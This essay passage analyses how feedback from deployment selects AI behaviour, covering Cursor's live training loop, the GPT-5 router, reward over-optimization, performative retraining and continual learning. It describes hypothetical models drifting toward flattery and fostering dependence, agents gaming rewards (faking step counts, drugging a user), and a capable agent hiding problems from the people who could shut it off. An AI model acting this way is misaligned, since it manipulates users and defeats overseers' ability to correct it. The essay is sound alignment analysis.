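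Records of use can be kept and trained on after a model's weights are replaced. Cursor and SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 together, and Cursor says the training data included trillions of tokens on how developers and agents work together in its editor. This periodic retraining doesn't depend on the five-hour loop.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI applied live learning to a smaller part of its product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. In its announcement, as quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI described the router as "continuously trained on real signals", including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. The quoted passage doesn't include how often OpenAI updated the router.

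Training the router doesn't change the weights of the models that write the answers. It can't make either model more flattering, but it can lead the router to send more messages to whichever model users like better. The router therefore selects among versions continuously, choosing separately for each message.

A router can optimize a proxy too. Suppose the fast model gets 30 per cent of a certain type of tax question wrong and the reasoning model gets 10 per cent wrong, but users notice only one error in five. They would spot errors in 6 per cent of the fast model's answers and 2 per cent of the reasoning model's. That difference might not outweigh their dislike of waiting, so their preferences would steer these questions to the less accurate model. The measure of correctness would favour the reasoning model, provided OpenAI could check the answers to that type of question.

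SemiAnalysis saw the router as the start of OpenAI's effort to make money from ChatGPT's huge audience. If OpenAI added revenue to the router's signals, the same process would select for revenue too. Users would have trouble noticing because the router works out of sight. Many hadn't realized that GPT-5 was a collection of models. Fortune (2025) reported that many users who complained about the launch blamed the router.

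OpenAI later removed the router for free users and subscribers on the $5 plan, hundreds of millions of people in total. They now get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they choose another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relays reporting by WIRED. For these users, OpenAI replaced a component that learned from live use with a fixed default. The Decoder argued that OpenAI should have taught people that a slower answer is often better. If most people do prefer speed, a router trained on their preferences would have come to choose the fast model more often anyway.

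### Recommendation systems

Learning from live use was common in other products before it was used for language models. Recommendation systems, which choose the next video or advertisement for each person, were already training on customers' reactions in real time. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a service in production, which may be fair if the claim is limited to large language models.

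*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes such a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. General-purpose machine-learning software keeps training and serving separate, so a model can't learn from customers' reactions while it is in use. Monolith joins the two, using people's reactions to recommendations to update the model that makes later ones. ByteDance put it into BytePlus Recommend, a recommendation service.

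Much of the engineering deals with scale. A recommender typically represents each user and each item by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. To save memory, some systems let several users or items share one embedding, which mixes up what the model learns about them. Monolith gives each its own, and limits the size of the embedding table by filtering out rarely seen users and items and letting old entries expire. Liu and colleagues found that they could trade some reliability for real-time learning. Cursor makes a similar trade when it gives up slow human review to keep its data fresh.

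Unlike Composer, a recommender selects from videos or advertisements that other people have made, so an update can't give it a new way to deceive anyone. But a recommender with an entry for each user can learn that one person keeps watching angry videos at night and show that person more of them, whereas Composer's updates blend everyone's reactions into one set of weights. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, by contrast, had to infer from the conversation which users it could exploit.

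Repeated contact with the same people also gives a recommender more opportunity to change them. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, a news service shifted its readers' interests, but a simulation can't show how often real recommenders do this. Programmers are probably harder to change in this way, because their code has to work regardless of what they have grown used to. Chatbots that people consult every day about their lives are more like recommenders in this respect.

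## How strong selection is under periodic releases and continuous updates

Composer's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year, 350 times as many as GPT-4o's five major releases. How much more selection this produces depends on how much each round can change a model and how much of that change lasts.

### What one choice among candidates can do

Suppose a developer has eight finished candidates and releases the one that scores highest in an A/B test. Identifying the winner takes three yes-or-no answers, or three bits of information, because each answer can halve the field. In general, a choice among n candidates carries at most log₂ n bits. Even if the test collected a million ratings, they affect the product only through those three bits. If staff would have released the same candidate whatever the ratings were, the ratings have no effect on the product.

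We can convert bits into a change in behaviour by assuming that the candidates' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The best of n candidates then beats the average by a predictable number of standard deviations, the usual measure of spread.

| Number of candidates | Most information in the choice | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.56 standard deviations |
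| 8 | 3 bits | 1.42 |
| 40 | 5.3 bits | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 3.24 |

If the candidates' approval ratings average 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of eight should score about 62.8. Each extra candidate adds less than the one before. Going from 8 to 1,000 means training 125 times as many models but only slightly more than doubles the best model's lead over the average.

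People usually worry about some trait other than the score itself, such as flattery. The average change in that trait from one release is

change in trait = i × ρ × σ × h,

where i is the lead from the table, ρ is the correlation between the score and the trait across the candidates, σ is the standard deviation of the trait, and h is the share of the winner's lead that lasts into later versions. Animal breeders use a very similar formula to predict how much milk the next generation of cows will give. If ρ is 0.3 and half of the lead lasts, choosing the best of eight makes the model more flattering by 1.42 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21 standard deviations. If ρ were −0.3, the model would become less flattering at the same rate.

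Random error in the test also lowers ρ. If the error varies as much as the true differences between candidates, the correlation between measured and true scores falls to about 0.71. The top scorer of eight candidates still appears to have a large lead over the average, but its true lead is only about one standard deviation.

### A year on each schedule

Five releases a year with eight candidates each provide at most 15 bits of selection. If each winner's whole lead lasted, and each new set of candidates varied as much as the last, the measured score would rise by 5 × 1.42 = 7.1 standard deviations. A single choice among forty candidates trained from the same starting point would raise it by only 2.16. Five rounds raise it more because each round builds on the previous winner.

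Under the less generous assumptions of the flattery example, five releases would make the model 1.07 standard deviations more flattering. The typical model at the end of the year would be more flattering than about 86 per cent of the original candidates. Most users would probably not notice the change in any single release, although the change over the year would be substantial.

The five-hour cycle is harder to put on this scale because its gradient updates also use individual reactions, each linked to the response that caused it. If Cursor only decided whether to keep each new checkpoint, 1,750 cycles would provide at most 1,750 bits. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in each two-hour cycle. If one request in ten produces a suggestion that somebody accepts or rejects, training could draw on up to 3.3 million bits per cycle, about a million times the three bits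 from a choice among eight candidates.

Most of those bits don't change the model in any useful or lasting way, because users' reactions are noisy and many updates cancel one another out. Taking 1,750 equal steps in random directions moves a model only about as far as 42 steps in a straight line, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Over many updates, a weak push that is always in the same direction adds up much faster than random variation. Suppose each update makes a model 0.01 units more flattering, and random variation adds or subtracts about 0.1 units. Nobody could see the push in a single update, but after 1,750 updates it would total 17.5 units, compared with about 4.2 from random variation. This is the main reason to worry about frequent updates even if each one is tiny.

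Pre-deployment tests can stop some of this drift if staff compare each checkpoint with a fixed version from months earlier. If the tests can detect a change of one unit, the drift would on average reach that size after 100 cycles, or about three weeks.

The size of each update matters too, since a single release can change a model as much as GPT-4o changed in April 2025. On either schedule, change slows once the model nearly always shows the rewarded behaviour, so the later updates in a year may add little.

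### Choosing and training against the same proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, directly compared reinforcement learning with choosing the best of several sampled responses. They wanted to know how far a developer can optimize a proxy before the real objective suffers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

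The optimization used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one, so the model's weights don't change.

The researchers measured how far each method moved the model's behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model's responses are as likely as before and grows as they become less typical of the original model. For best-of-n it is

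KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence can't exceed this figure. With eight responses, the limit is 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits. That is less than the three bits needed to identify the winning response, because the original model might have written that response anyway.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these two curves:

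best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

In both formulas, α measures how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gold score is 0.80 with eight candidates and peaks at 1.0 at d = 2, which takes about 147. It returns to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after testing up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

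Reinforcement learning covers that distance far more easily. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, but in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence for the same improvement. At the same proxy score, the two methods had similar gold scores, though reinforcement learning started slightly behind and reached a higher peak.

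The comparison suggests that the risk depends less on whether a developer uses gradient updates than on how strongly it optimizes the proxy. Choosing among a few candidates limits that optimization. To raise a score by five standard deviations in a single choice, a developer would need about 2 million candidates, and no company trains that many models. A reinforcement learning run can continue optimizing until the proxy no longer measures what it did. However, Gao and colleagues chose among responses, not finished versions, so their curves may not describe A/B tests, although the arithmetic of choosing the best of n is the same.

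Over-optimization has more than one cause. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any proxy gain that is real equals

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise).

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true value, three quarters of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in true value, however hard the developer optimizes. Noise of this kind wastes effort but never makes the model worse, so something else must cause the decline in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then score absurdly long ones highly.

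Fresh feedback can repair this mistake, because people get to judge the absurdly long answers. Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if a developer split reinforcement learning into k rounds and trained a new reward model for each. Under simplifying assumptions, the gold score becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

With invented values again (α = 1, β = 0.5 and a total distance d = 5), one long round gives a gold score of 0.98, and five rounds with fresh feedback give 5.0. The formula gives 19.6 for 1,750 rounds, but that figure is unreliable because the researchers expected the formula to fail above some number of rounds. They also derived it without running the repeated experiment. Still, the higher scores with more rounds favour Cursor's argument that training on fresh conversations reduces over-optimization.

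New labels can't correct an error in the labels themselves. In the experiment the gold model was right by definition, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may prefer answers that only appear to meet their needs. A chatbot company could retrain its reward model every five hours on new thumbs-up ratings and predict more and more accurately what people approve of. If people approve of flattery, the reward model will then favour flattery more reliably.

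More feedback of the same kind also has diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, the true gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For the divergence of best-of-eight, 1.20, the limit is 1.55σ. Choosing the best of eight with a perfect measure gives 1.42σ, so it is already close to the most that any method could achieve with so little movement.

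Raising the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million increases the possible gain by only about 40 per cent. In the experiments, a curve based on the square root of ln M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score when the labels were free of noise, and about 95 or 96 per cent when they were noisy. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on ln M fitted about equally well.

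Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of feedback collected. If every five-hour cycle brought the same amount of feedback, a year's worth would justify only about 7.5 more units of KL divergence than a single cycle. A live loop that let the model move by a fixed amount each cycle would soon exceed this limit. The calculation assumes that the developer chooses its comparisons in advance and that what people want stays the same. But users of a live product see what the current model writes, and this may change what they want.

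### When a model changes its own training data

A bank's model predicts that a customer will probably fail to repay a loan, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to fail. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. They treat the data as a function of the deployed model. If θ stands for the model's weights, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears after the model goes into service. A developer that retrains on the latest data then repeats

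next θ = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(current θ).

Retraining settles if it reaches a model that is already the best one for the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Three numbers determine whether retraining is sure to get there. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can move when the model moves by one unit. The other two describe the loss. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so the data pin that model down firmly, and β limits how strongly the slope of the loss can react to a change in the data or the model. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so repeated retraining settles whenever

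ε < γ/β.

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, test the condition on a very simple model, a single number θ that should match the average of the data. That average is 10 + εθ, and γ/β is 1, so the condition is ε < 1. For example, θ could be a chatbot's warmth on an invented scale. People who have never used a chatbot rate a warmth of 10 highest, and each unit of warmth they get used to raises their ideal by ε.

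| Number of retrainings | Warmth if ε = 0.5 | Warmth if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

With ε = 0.5, the warmth levels off at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. With ε = 1.2, each retraining adds more warmth than the one before, until the chatbot can't get any warmer or somebody intervenes. Even in the first case, the chatbot ends up twice as warm as people originally wanted, and users' ratings show they are content throughout.

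With more frequent retraining, warmth reaches its stable point sooner. If ε were 0.9, warmth would settle at 100. Starting from 10, it would reach about 47 after five retrainings and come within one unit of 100 after 43, which would take nine days at five hours each. This assumes that users adapt fully before each retraining. If they need a month to get used to a warmer chatbot, ratings collected five hours after an update mostly reflect their old tastes, so the loop can't move faster than their tastes change.

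Some loops never settle. For example, a navigation app might recommend a side road whenever it predicts the road will be empty. Drivers follow the recommendation and fill the road, so the retrained app predicts that it will be busy and sends everyone elsewhere. The road empties, and the next version recommends it again. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

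A stable model may also differ from the one that performs best once people have reacted to it. In another of their examples, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome for two groups of people. Suppose the true chances are 70 and 30 per cent without any influence from the predictions, and each point by which a prediction differs from 50 moves the true chance 0.2 points in the same direction. Repeated retraining settles on predictions of 75 and 25 per cent, which match the true chances that result. A model that predicts 83 and 17 per cent has a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. Its predictions are too extreme, but they make the outcomes easier to predict, which reduces the average error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

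Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it doesn't reward a model for influencing people in this way. An A/B test, like Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, might reward it if the two models served separate groups of users long enough for each group to react.

Nobody can use this theory to calculate whether a chatbot will settle. The condition requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which large neural networks don't have, and nobody has measured ε for the users of a language model. Perdomo and colleagues show that when any of the assumptions fails, retraining may not settle, but it still can. The theory is most useful for showing that more rounds of retraining don't necessarily mean more change, because a loop with weak feedback stops by itself, though strong feedback can make a loop go badly wrong in five releases.

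### Deploying after every update or after many

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues separate the decision of when to update a model from the decision of when to deploy it, which developers often combine. In greedy deployment, the learner updates the model on one example and deploys it immediately. In lazy deployment, it updates the model many times on data from the same deployed version before deploying the result. Cursor's loop is closer to greedy deployment, though it uses large batches, and versioned releases are closer to lazy deployment.

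Greedy and lazy deployment both reach the stable point if ε < γ/β. With greedy deployment, the effective steepness of the loss is γ − εβ. When people barely react to the model, ε is small, so the effective steepness is close to γ and greedy deployment works as well as ordinary training. As ε approaches γ/β, the effective steepness falls towards zero and each update makes little progress. Lazy deployment does better there because the data stay fixed while the model trains on them.

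Experiments agreed with the theory. In a simulation of a bank scoring loan applicants who altered their records to look creditworthy, greedy deployment was better when applicants could make only small changes. At a sensitivity of 100, far beyond the limit of about 0.01 for that problem, lazy deployment was much better, especially when it collected more data between deployments.

Lazy deployment also needs far fewer releases. To reduce the expected squared distance from the stable model to 0.01, greedy deployment needs on the order of 100 examples and 100 deployments. Lazy deployment needs on the order of 10 deployments and 1,000 examples if the number of examples collected per round grows with the square of the round number. These figures omit problem-dependent constants, but they illustrate how a developer can update less often by collecting more data per update.

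For the failure stories, this means that a slow release schedule doesn't stop a model from ending up where feedback would take it. A company that releases a new version every two months, each trained on plenty of feedback, could end up with much the same model as one that updates several times a day. The slower company's staff have more time to examine the model along the way, but that helps only if they look for the right thing.

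*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models institutions and applicants who keep adapting to each other, as in lending or hiring, and shows that faster retraining can lead to a state in which unqualified applicants who game the system prevail. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that simple retraining can settle on a worse model than necessary, and that the problem grows when each round uses few examples. Adding regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme weights, corrected both problems in the paper's setting. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier versions settles on a stable model in a wider range of problems than retraining on the newest data alone.

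That last result conflicts with Cursor's practice of training almost entirely on the current checkpoint's conversations. A loop that uses only fresh data has no record of what users wanted before the model influenced them.

### Retraining that settles in a bad place

Strategic applicants and flattered users both want something the developer doesn't. Retraining can go wrong even without such a conflict, according to *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the AI system and its users have the same goals. Users adapt how they write their prompts, the prompts only partly reveal what users mean, and the developer retrains greedily, always favouring whatever the data so far suggest is best and never trying alternatives to learn more.

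The system can settle on a pattern of prompts and responses worse than the best one available because neither side has tried the better pattern often enough. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability in every version of the problem they study.

An invented example shows why the probability is never zero. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a vague request by guessing, which satisfies 50 per cent of users, or by asking a question, which satisfies 70 per cent. The probability that the first three users who get a question all dislike it is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If that happens, a greedy developer will conclude that asking doesn't work. The chatbot will then stop asking, so no new data will correct the mistake. Updating more often could make this mistake more likely if it leads the developer to decide after fewer trials.

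In some versions of the problem, the system also ends in a state strictly worse than where it began, and a tiny change in the numbers would not remove these cases. The result matters for the failure stories because it requires neither a misleading proxy nor a model with goals of its own. It is a weaker kind of failure than the one Christiano describes, though, because nothing in the model gains influence.

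One remedy is to keep trying responses that currently look worse, though this makes the product somewhat worse for the users who receive them. Developers do some of this when they test several quite different candidates before a release. Continuous updates that make small changes to one shared model test a narrower range of responses, unless the developer deliberately adds variety.

### Rewards that arrive late

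A training loop can reward only what it can measure before the next update, so a trait whose benefits take a month to appear has no advantage when updates come every five hours, and may be at a disadvantage.

Suppose a chatbot develops a habit of urging people to consult it before every decision. Some users find this pushy, so the habit lowers today's approval by 1 point. It also makes people depend on the chatbot, which raises the share still using it a month later by 5 points. If the chatbot is updated every five hours based on immediate approval, all 1,750 updates in a year push against the habit. A month-long A/B test that counts returning users would favour it. Five choices based on such tests could therefore make the chatbot more influential, even though the 1,750 updates would make it less so.

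Delay also limits the number of rounds. If each round has to wait for the previous one's results, then

rounds per year ≤ 365 / delay in days.

A measure that takes a month allows about 12 rounds of selection a year, and one that takes a year allows one. Twelve choices among eight candidates carry at most 36 bits of information. A version must also stay in service long enough to be responsible for the result. If half of users normally return after a month, a developer needs about 20,000 people on each version to detect a 1-percentage-point difference in that rate with reasonable confidence, and they must all keep the same version for the whole month. A checkpoint that lasts five hours can't be tested this way unless the developer keeps a copy running for a separate group of users.

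This makes slow influence harder to select for, but there are two ways around the limit. One is a trait that improves both fast and slow measures. Flattery wins approval immediately, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were also more willing to return to the model that agreed with them. In the formula for a change in a trait, the fast measure correlates positively with the slow one, so frequent updates for approval increase dependence even if nobody measures it.

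The other way is to predict the slow outcome. A developer can record which conversations came before a user's return a month later, train a reward model on those records and use its predictions as a reward every five hours. After the initial month of collecting records, each update optimizes for predicted long-term return. Han and colleagues found retention much harder to predict than hearts, so the predictions would probably be noisy. Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that the predictions would become less reliable as the chatbot moved away from the behaviour in the records, and collecting new records would take another month.

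The delay argument also applies only to traits created by deployment rewards. If ordinary training had already produced a model with long-term aims, as Christiano feared, a fast loop would not necessarily remove them, because the model could do useful work every hour without losing reward for what it planned to do next year.

Slow measures can also favour what is good for people, depending on what the developer counts. A developer could run the month-long test of the pushy chatbot with 20,000 users per version, ask them whether they were glad they had followed its advice, and release the version whose users regretted it least.

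## Planned continual learning and what it would change

A month-long test needs versions that stay fixed, but continual learning would let a system keep changing while people use it. Developers could build continual learning in several ways, which differ in whether the weights change and how many users each lesson affects.

### Four designs

- In central retraining, one shared model learns from everybody's use, and all users get the new weights. Cursor's five-hour loop works this way.
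- In per-copy learning, each deployed copy adjusts its own weights.
- In merged learning, copies learn separately, and the developer regularly combines their changes into one model.
- In note-keeping, the weights stay fixed. The system writes notes, instructions or skills (reusable procedures and pieces of code) and reads them again in later tasks.

Suppose a thousand hospitals use the same assistant, and doctors in Leeds keep shortening its discharge letters. With central retraining, letters get shorter everywhere if most hospitals make similar cuts. Per-copy learning shortens letters only in Leeds, while merged learning shortens them a little at every hospital. With note-keeping, the Leeds copy writes a note such as "keep discharge letters under one page", which a doctor can read and delete.

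Companies already use two of these designs. Cursor and Meta have retrained shared models on live use, while Claude and ChatGPT keep notes about their users. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that note-keeping has become popular for agents whose makers can't change the underlying model's weights. It also cites a recipe for retraining agents automatically that OpenAI published in November 2025. ByteDance's Monolith, which keeps a separate entry for each user, comes closest to per-copy learning, but it only recommends items. Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and each version's weights would be shaped by that organisation's staff.

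### Changing each copy's weights

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined several published methods by which a model trains itself. One of them, SEAgent, is for agents that operate a computer, and it works in a cycle:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks.
2. The system identifies its recent failures and the steps that caused them.
3. It generates new tasks that practise those steps, and makes them harder as the agent improves.
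4. Training on these tasks changes the agent's weights, and the cycle begins again.

SEAgent used this method to train a single model, but in principle every deployed copy could run the same cycle on its own failures.

One obstacle is forgetting. For example, a model with a single weight, w, might have an error of (w − 1)² when it writes letters and (w + 1)² when it books appointments. Training on letters moves w to 1. If the model then trains only on appointments, w moves to −1 and the error on letters rises from 0 to 4. Training on both together leaves w at 0, with an error of 1 on each. A large model has enough weights to do both jobs well if it trains on them together, but a copy that learns only from its current work gets no further training on earlier tasks.

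Keeping a separate model for each user would also be expensive. Kimi K2.5, the base model for Cursor's Composer 2, has a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a private copy for each of a million users would take a million terabytes of storage. Training a small add-on of a billion weights for each user would cut that to a thousand terabytes, but the provider would still have to load the right add-on for every request and pay for the training.

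A single copy also gets very little feedback. If its users approve of half its answers, the approval rate measured from 20 ratings has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. For a shared model with two million ratings, the standard error would be about 0.04 points. No single programmer produces the billions of tokens that Cursor uses for each update to Composer.

### Merging what copies learn

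Federated averaging, which Google researchers developed to train models on data that stays on people's phones, is a standard way to merge separate learning. A server sends the current weights to many devices, each device trains on its own data for a while, and the server collects the results and averages them. If device k trained on nₖ of the n examples and ended with weights θₖ, the new shared weights are

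θ = (n₁/n)θ₁ + (n₂/n)θ₂ + … + (n_K/n)θ_K.

Averaging weakens individual quirks and preserves shared ones. Suppose a thousand copies have equal amounts of data. If one becomes 10 units more flattering and the others don't change, the merged model becomes 0.01 units more flattering. If every copy becomes 0.1 units more flattering because users everywhere reward it, so does the merged model. Merging offers some protection against one copy that goes wrong, but none against a flawed proxy that all of them learn from.

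Merging also has drawbacks. Sending a trillion weights back from each of a thousand copies would move about a thousand terabytes per round. Averaging can also spoil specialised skills. In the single-weight example, averaging a copy that only writes letters with one that only books appointments gives w = 0, which does each job worse than the specialist did. A developer can keep the copies similar by merging more often, but that means moving more data.

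### Learning without changing weights

Note-keeping avoids these problems because the weights don't change, but the system has to write useful notes. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models playing text-based games. Rules written by people, each 15 to 38 words long, raised the models' success rate from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent. The models could therefore follow good advice, although people also had to tell the system which rules suited which game.

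Rules that the system derived from its own games gave no reliable improvement. It did 3.75 points better when it studied a step-by-step record of each game than when it studied a summary, but 1.9 points worse than with no learned rules. A more elaborate search, which played 642 games to develop its rules, gained 1.25 points, too few to rule out chance. The researchers read 32 of the learned rules and judged only seven to be sound strategies that the model could carry out. Nine were plausible but too general, and the other sixteen were shortcuts, wrong or malformed.

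Larger models may write better notes. In Das and colleagues' tests of three more capable models, agents that revised their own notes, instructions or skills completed 47 per cent of later tasks, and agents that didn't completed 36 per cent. Those tasks came from a search for cases where self-revision also caused harm, so the gain may not be typical.

### What each design adds to selection

Selection on deployment outcomes requires variation, a way to measure results, inheritance and enough rounds. If a model has fixed weights and no saved notes, outcomes can't carry over within a version. The planned continual learning designs change this to different degrees.

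| Design | Variation | Measure | Inheritance | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central retraining | Different responses from one model, as before | Live reactions, which now change the weights | Reaches every user | Several a day in Cursor's case |
| Per-copy learning | New differences between copies | Each copy's own results | Stays within a copy unless somebody duplicates it | As often as the copy trains |
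| Merged learning | New differences between copies until the next merge | Each copy's own results | Reaches every copy, weakened by averaging | One for each merge, plus local training |
| Note-keeping | New differences between sets of notes | Task results and users' reactions | Lasts as long as the notes, and reaches any copy that reads them | Potentially one per task |

Periodic retraining on user feedback already meets all four conditions, so continual learning through central retraining would mainly add more rounds. If each copy learned separately, there would also be a population of different systems in use at the same time, which versioned releases lack. Suppose a company has a hundred sales assistants that have each learned from their own customers, and every quarter it replaces the ten with the lowest sales with duplicates of the top ten. The company would be running on its real customers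 the outer loop from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, perhaps without thinking of it as training.

Continual learning would also weaken Boudry and Friederich's argument that AI systems are domesticated because people control their reproduction. A sales manager who copies the best-selling assistant controls its reproduction but knows only its sales figures, not what changed in its weights. Each copy would also have its own history, so the developer would have no single earlier version of the whole group to restore.

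### The case for learning from experience

The best-known argument for continual learning is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and that imitating people can't produce discoveries people haven't made. They also argue that a strong agent will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating artificial data, whereas its own experience gets richer as it improves. Their early example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

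Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years, in what they call streams, instead of in short conversations from which they retain nothing. They also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they measure the consequences of an agent's actions, such as whether somebody enjoyed a cake made from its recipe or how a student did in an exam. At present, an expert usually judges an answer by reading it, so an agent can't learn a strategy the expert undervalues.

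An agent that learns in streams would accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain, and this would remove some of the protection that delay gives against slow influence. Reinforcement learning can do this with a value function, an estimate of all future reward from a given situation. Let the reward be 1 for each day a user returns, and let each later day count 1 per cent less than the day before. A user who will always return is then worth

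1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Suppose a pushy message lowers reward by 1 unit today but raises the chance of keeping the user by 5 percentage points, and keeping the user is worth 100 units. The message's expected value is 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4. Once the agent has a good value function, it can learn to send the message without waiting to see whether this user stays. Silver and Sutton's possible reward signals include visits, likes and profit, as well as health and exam results. The developer's choice among these signals heavily affects what the agent learns to do over the long term.

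Investors are interested in the idea. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round. The funding doesn't show that the method will work outside games and mathematics, where a program can check each result exactly.

People who expect AI systems to learn continually disagree about whether this requires changing the weights. Silver and Sutton's definition of a reinforcement learning algorithm includes systems that adapt only through the text they receive. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that AI systems will learn throughout deployment by the time they contribute heavily to AI research, possibly through something as simple as shared context (text that many copies read). On that view, developers may get most of the benefit without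 solving the problem of forgetting. Ray and Goyal's results give reason to doubt this, but they come from two small models playing text games, so they are weak evidence about much larger systems.

### A reward that users can correct

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent pursuing a long-term goal gives people fewer chances to intervene, and that it may be harder to interpret if it no longer thinks in human terms. Their main safeguard is a reward that users can correct. A neural network would combine signals from the world into a reward suited to the user's goal, and the combination would gradually change in response to the user's satisfaction.

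For example, an assistant could help a woman get fit by using the reward

R = a × (thousands of steps a day) + b × (hours of sleep).

One plan gives her 14,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, and a gentler one gives her 9,000 steps and 8 hours. If a is 1 and b is 0, the exhausting plan scores 14 and the gentler one scores 9. After she complains, the system raises b to 2, and the gentler plan scores higher, 25 to 24. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a dangerous goal in the same way, by noticing trouble and changing the reward before the damage became severe. They compare this with how people revise the goals they set one another, and say that neither process guarantees perfect alignment.

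They see two other benefits for safety. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and it could notice that it is distressing people and stop. Second, experiments in the physical world take time, which may limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align AI systems of this kind, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning and probably need long-term goals. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the correction scheme would fail because a capable agent could cheat on every signal the scheme might use. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts sleep, the agent could drug the user.

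In the fitness example, a tracker on a paint shaker might record 60,000 steps, which would earn more reward than either honest plan for any positive value of a. If the woman notices and the system sets a to 0, drugging her for 16 hours a night earns more than letting her sleep for 8. Changing a and b only changes which form of cheating earns the most reward. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". Adding a signal for human distress doesn't solve the problem, because an agent could earn more by forcing people to show less distress or altering them so that they do.

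Byrnes accepts that developers can fix such failures for now by turning the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to stop working once an agent can plan around the people who might turn it off, since it would then hide the problem from them. Until then the method would keep producing impressive products, so nobody could tell from commercial success that the failure was near. Silver and Sutton's proposal is close to the repeated revision of rewards in Christiano's 2021 story. Under it, AI systems would also learn from results, which the story requires and most current products don't do.

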